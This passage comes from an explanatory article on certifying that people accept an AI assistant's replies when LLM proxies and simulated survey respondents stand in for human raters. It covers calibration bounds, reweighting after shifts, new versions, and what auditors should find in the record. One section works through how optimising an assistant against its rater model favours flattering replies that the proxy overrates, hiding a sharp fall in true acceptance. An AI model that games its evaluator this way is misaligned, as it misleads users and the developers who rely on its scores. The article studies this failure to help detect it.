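| School mathematics | All eight | Around 20 or fewer | Around 40 or fewer |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo came next on opinions. All eight models are old and current ones may do better, though GPT-5 mini, the newest, was worth fewer people than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

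The figure of 58 people is less useful than it sounds because the experiments used a wider interval than the one in step 3, designed to hold at any sample size. If calibration selected 116 answers for our developer's yes-or-no question, the lower end of the wider interval would reach 80% only if all 116 simulated respondents said yes. With the interval in step 3, 103 yeses would be enough, if calibration on that interval also selected 116 answers.

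The guarantee is weak with few calibration questions, because the proven coverage is roughly 1 − α − √(2/m), where m is the number of calibration questions. With 231 questions, three fifths of the opinion set, the proven coverage is 86% rather than 95%, and getting within one point of 95% would take 20,000 questions. The method did much better in practice, with estimated miss rates on held-out questions close to or below the target.

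The other limit, which more questions would not remove, is that coverage is an average over questions drawn at random from the same source as the calibration questions. If 5% of those questions concern immigration and the interval misses on all of them but no others, coverage is still 95%, yet a developer who knows that the new question is about immigration has an interval that is certain to be wrong. If the calibration set contains no immigration questions, the guarantee does not apply to them. As with conformal bounds, a developer who issues certificates only when the lower end of the interval reaches 80% will tend to select the cases where the model is too optimistic.

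The method also needs a large archive. Every opinion question in the experiments had at least 400 human answers, and every mathematics question at least 100. With fewer than 40 calibration questions, a limit of 2.5% allows no misses. The method could suit a polling organisation with decades of surveys, or a question that nobody can put to people in time. Our developer can ask people directly, and 14 unanimous raters are enough to certify one immigration reply at 80%.

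### What can change after certification

A certificate can become out of date even without new topics. The usual fix is to reweight the old judgments so that their mix matches the current one, as in the weighting by age described earlier. The table shows when this works.

| What changes | Assumption that fails | Can reweighting repair it? | Human sample that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of requests or people | Old and new cases come from the same distribution | Yes, if the old sample includes every kind of case | Random new cases, judged by a new random sample of people |
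| The assistant's outputs are optimised against the rater model | The proxy's average error is the same on old and new outputs | Only for faults that the developer can recognise in the old sample | Judgments of randomly chosen optimised outputs |
| The assistant has a new version | The judged replies come from the system in use | Not if it writes different replies | Judgments of the new version's replies |
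| The proxy has a new version | One proxy rated both the labelled sample and the pool | No, but rerunning the proxy can | None, if the old judgments played no part in choosing the new proxy |
| Public opinion | People judge a given reply as they did before | No | New people judging the old replies |

Changes in the mix of replies are the easiest to deal with because the developer can calculate their effect from the old judgments. In the invented table, replies about forms make up 60% of the total and the other two kinds 20% each. If the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%, average acceptance falls from 84.4% to 80.1%.

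When the mix changes in more complicated ways, the developer has to model the weights. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Guerdan and co-authors that combines reweighting with a model of how people respond. The estimate is valid if either the weight model or the response model is right. But if the old sample contains no judgments of some kind of reply, the developer has to rely on the response model alone for that kind. This requires assuming that the model still holds there, which is the assumption that failed to carry over to immigration.

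### Optimising against the rater model

A developer with a rater model will want to use it to improve the assistant, either by training the assistant to score higher or by generating several replies and showing the user the highest-scoring one. Both methods favour replies that the rater model overrates.

Suppose one in ten of the assistant's replies flatters the user. People accept 50% of the flattering replies, but the rater model predicts 95%. People accept 88% of all other replies, as the model predicts. Before optimisation, average acceptance is 84.2% and the predicted average is 88.7%, so the correction is −4.5 points. The developer then has the assistant write eight replies to each request and shows the one the rater model scores highest. At least one of the eight is flattering 57% of the time, and in those cases the user always sees a flattering reply.

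| | Before | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering replies shown | 10% | 57% |
| Predicted acceptance | 88.7% | 92.0% |
| Prediction with the old correction | 84.2% | 87.5% |
| True acceptance | 84.2% | 66.4% |

The corrected estimate rises by three points while true acceptance falls by 18. The developer would think that optimisation had worked.

Reweighting can correct the estimate in this example if the developer has noticed the flattery. About 30 of the 300 old judgments concern flattering replies. Giving each of those a weight of 5.7 and the others a weight of 0.48 produces the right answer, but reduces the effective sample size to about 87. If the optimised assistant has developed a fault that never appeared in the old sample, no set of weights can correct for it. This risk is greater with training than with choosing among eight replies, because training can make the assistant write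 things it would not have written before.

A fresh sample of 50 randomly chosen optimised replies would be enough to expose a failure this large, because people would accept about 33 of them when the developer expected 44. To get a new certificate, the developer should finish optimising before drawing a labelled sample from the optimised outputs and using it to correct the proxy. The corrected average is valid even though the assistant has exploited the proxy's mistakes, as long as nobody uses the new judgments for further optimisation. Conformal tail risk control follows the same order, because it uses human scores of the outputs that pass the filter.

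### New versions of the assistant and the proxy

The old certificate covers only the old version's replies, so the developer needs a full new sample to certify a new version of the assistant, even one that may well be better. A smaller sample can serve as an alarm between certificates. For example, the developer could collect 100 fresh judgments and suspend the certificate if 77 or fewer are acceptances. If true acceptance is still 84.4%, this rule causes a false alarm about 3% of the time. It catches a fall to 70% about 95% of the time and a fall to 75% about 71% of the time. But it misses a fall to 79% roughly two times in three, so passing the check does not renew the certificate. A developer who checks every month should use a betting test or another sequential method, because the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each check.

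Replacing the proxy is less serious. Average acceptance depends on people and replies, so a certificate for it remains valid when the proxy changes. But any later calculation that combines the two versions fails. If the old proxy rated the labelled sample and the new one, which is three points more lenient, rates the pool, then at λ = 0.49 the estimate is about 1.5 points too high. The developer can avoid this by running the new proxy on both sets. Certificates that use the proxy on every new reply are more fragile, because a conformal margin or a filter's cutoff is valid for only one version of the proxy. The developer has to recompute it when the version changes.

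A newer model is not always a better proxy. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them fill in another as that person. They then checked whether the simulated scores on the two questionnaires correlated in the same way as the human scores. Of three successive releases of Meta's Llama model, the newest did worst on two of the three main measures. Raising the temperature 0.4 above its default also increased the average error in these correlations for all three models in the main test, for example from 0.25 to 0.36 for Llama 3.1. A supplier that updates a model or changes a default without notice could therefore make a developer's proxy less accurate.

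### Shifts in opinion

People may become more or less tolerant of an assistant's replies, perhaps after a widely reported mistake. Reweighting the old judgments cannot correct for this shift, because they record what people thought before it. Simulated respondents are unlikely to reveal it either, as their training data may predate it. If only the population's age structure has changed, reweighting the old judgments by age is enough.

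The developer can separate a shift in opinion from a change in the assistant by showing the old replies to new people, recruited in the same way and asked the same question. Small shifts take many judgments to detect. For the system in the invented table, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 84.4% to the 80% threshold requires about 930 judgments at each date. A new certificate needs only about 500, because it compares acceptance with a fixed threshold instead of with another estimate. Certifying again is therefore the better choice unless the developer needs to know why acceptance fell.

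### What an auditor should find in the record

An auditor can check a certificate only if the developer kept enough information to recompute it.

| Entry | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Claim | The threshold, the error rate, whether the claim concerns one output, an average, a share or several groups, and the exact question that raters saw |
| Population | Who counts as a member, and any groups named in advance |
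| Sampling | The source of raters, response rate, dates, exclusion rules and weights; how the developer drew the replies; how many each person judged |
| Proxy | The exact model version, settings, full prompts and profiles, with every raw rating |
| Data split | Which judgments the developer used to build or choose the proxy, to set λ and to correct the estimate |
| Bound | The formula, the stopping rule, and whether the guarantee holds at the actual sample size or only approximately |
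| Expiry | The changes, check results and date that end the certificate |

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), written for surveys about computer security, adds that the method for simulated respondents should specify repeated runs, which show how much the answers vary, and the rule for combining them into one response. The raw ratings matter because suppliers withdraw old models, so an auditor may be unable to run the proxy again. If the auditor can run it, a few dozen cases should be enough to check whether the recorded version and prompts produce ratings similar to the recorded ones.

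The data split is harder to verify, because a developer could try many prompts on the final judgments and not report it. It would help if the developer, like Bafna and colleagues, made a dated registration of the model, prompts and analysis before people judged the first reply. The auditor should also ask for abandoned attempts, since each one was another chance to get a false certificate.

The certificate should expire as soon as the developer changes the assistant's model, its instructions or the filter on its replies, or when a check on fresh judgments fails. It should also have a final expiry date in case none of these happens. That date is partly a guess, because a sample collected at one time can't show how fast opinion will change.
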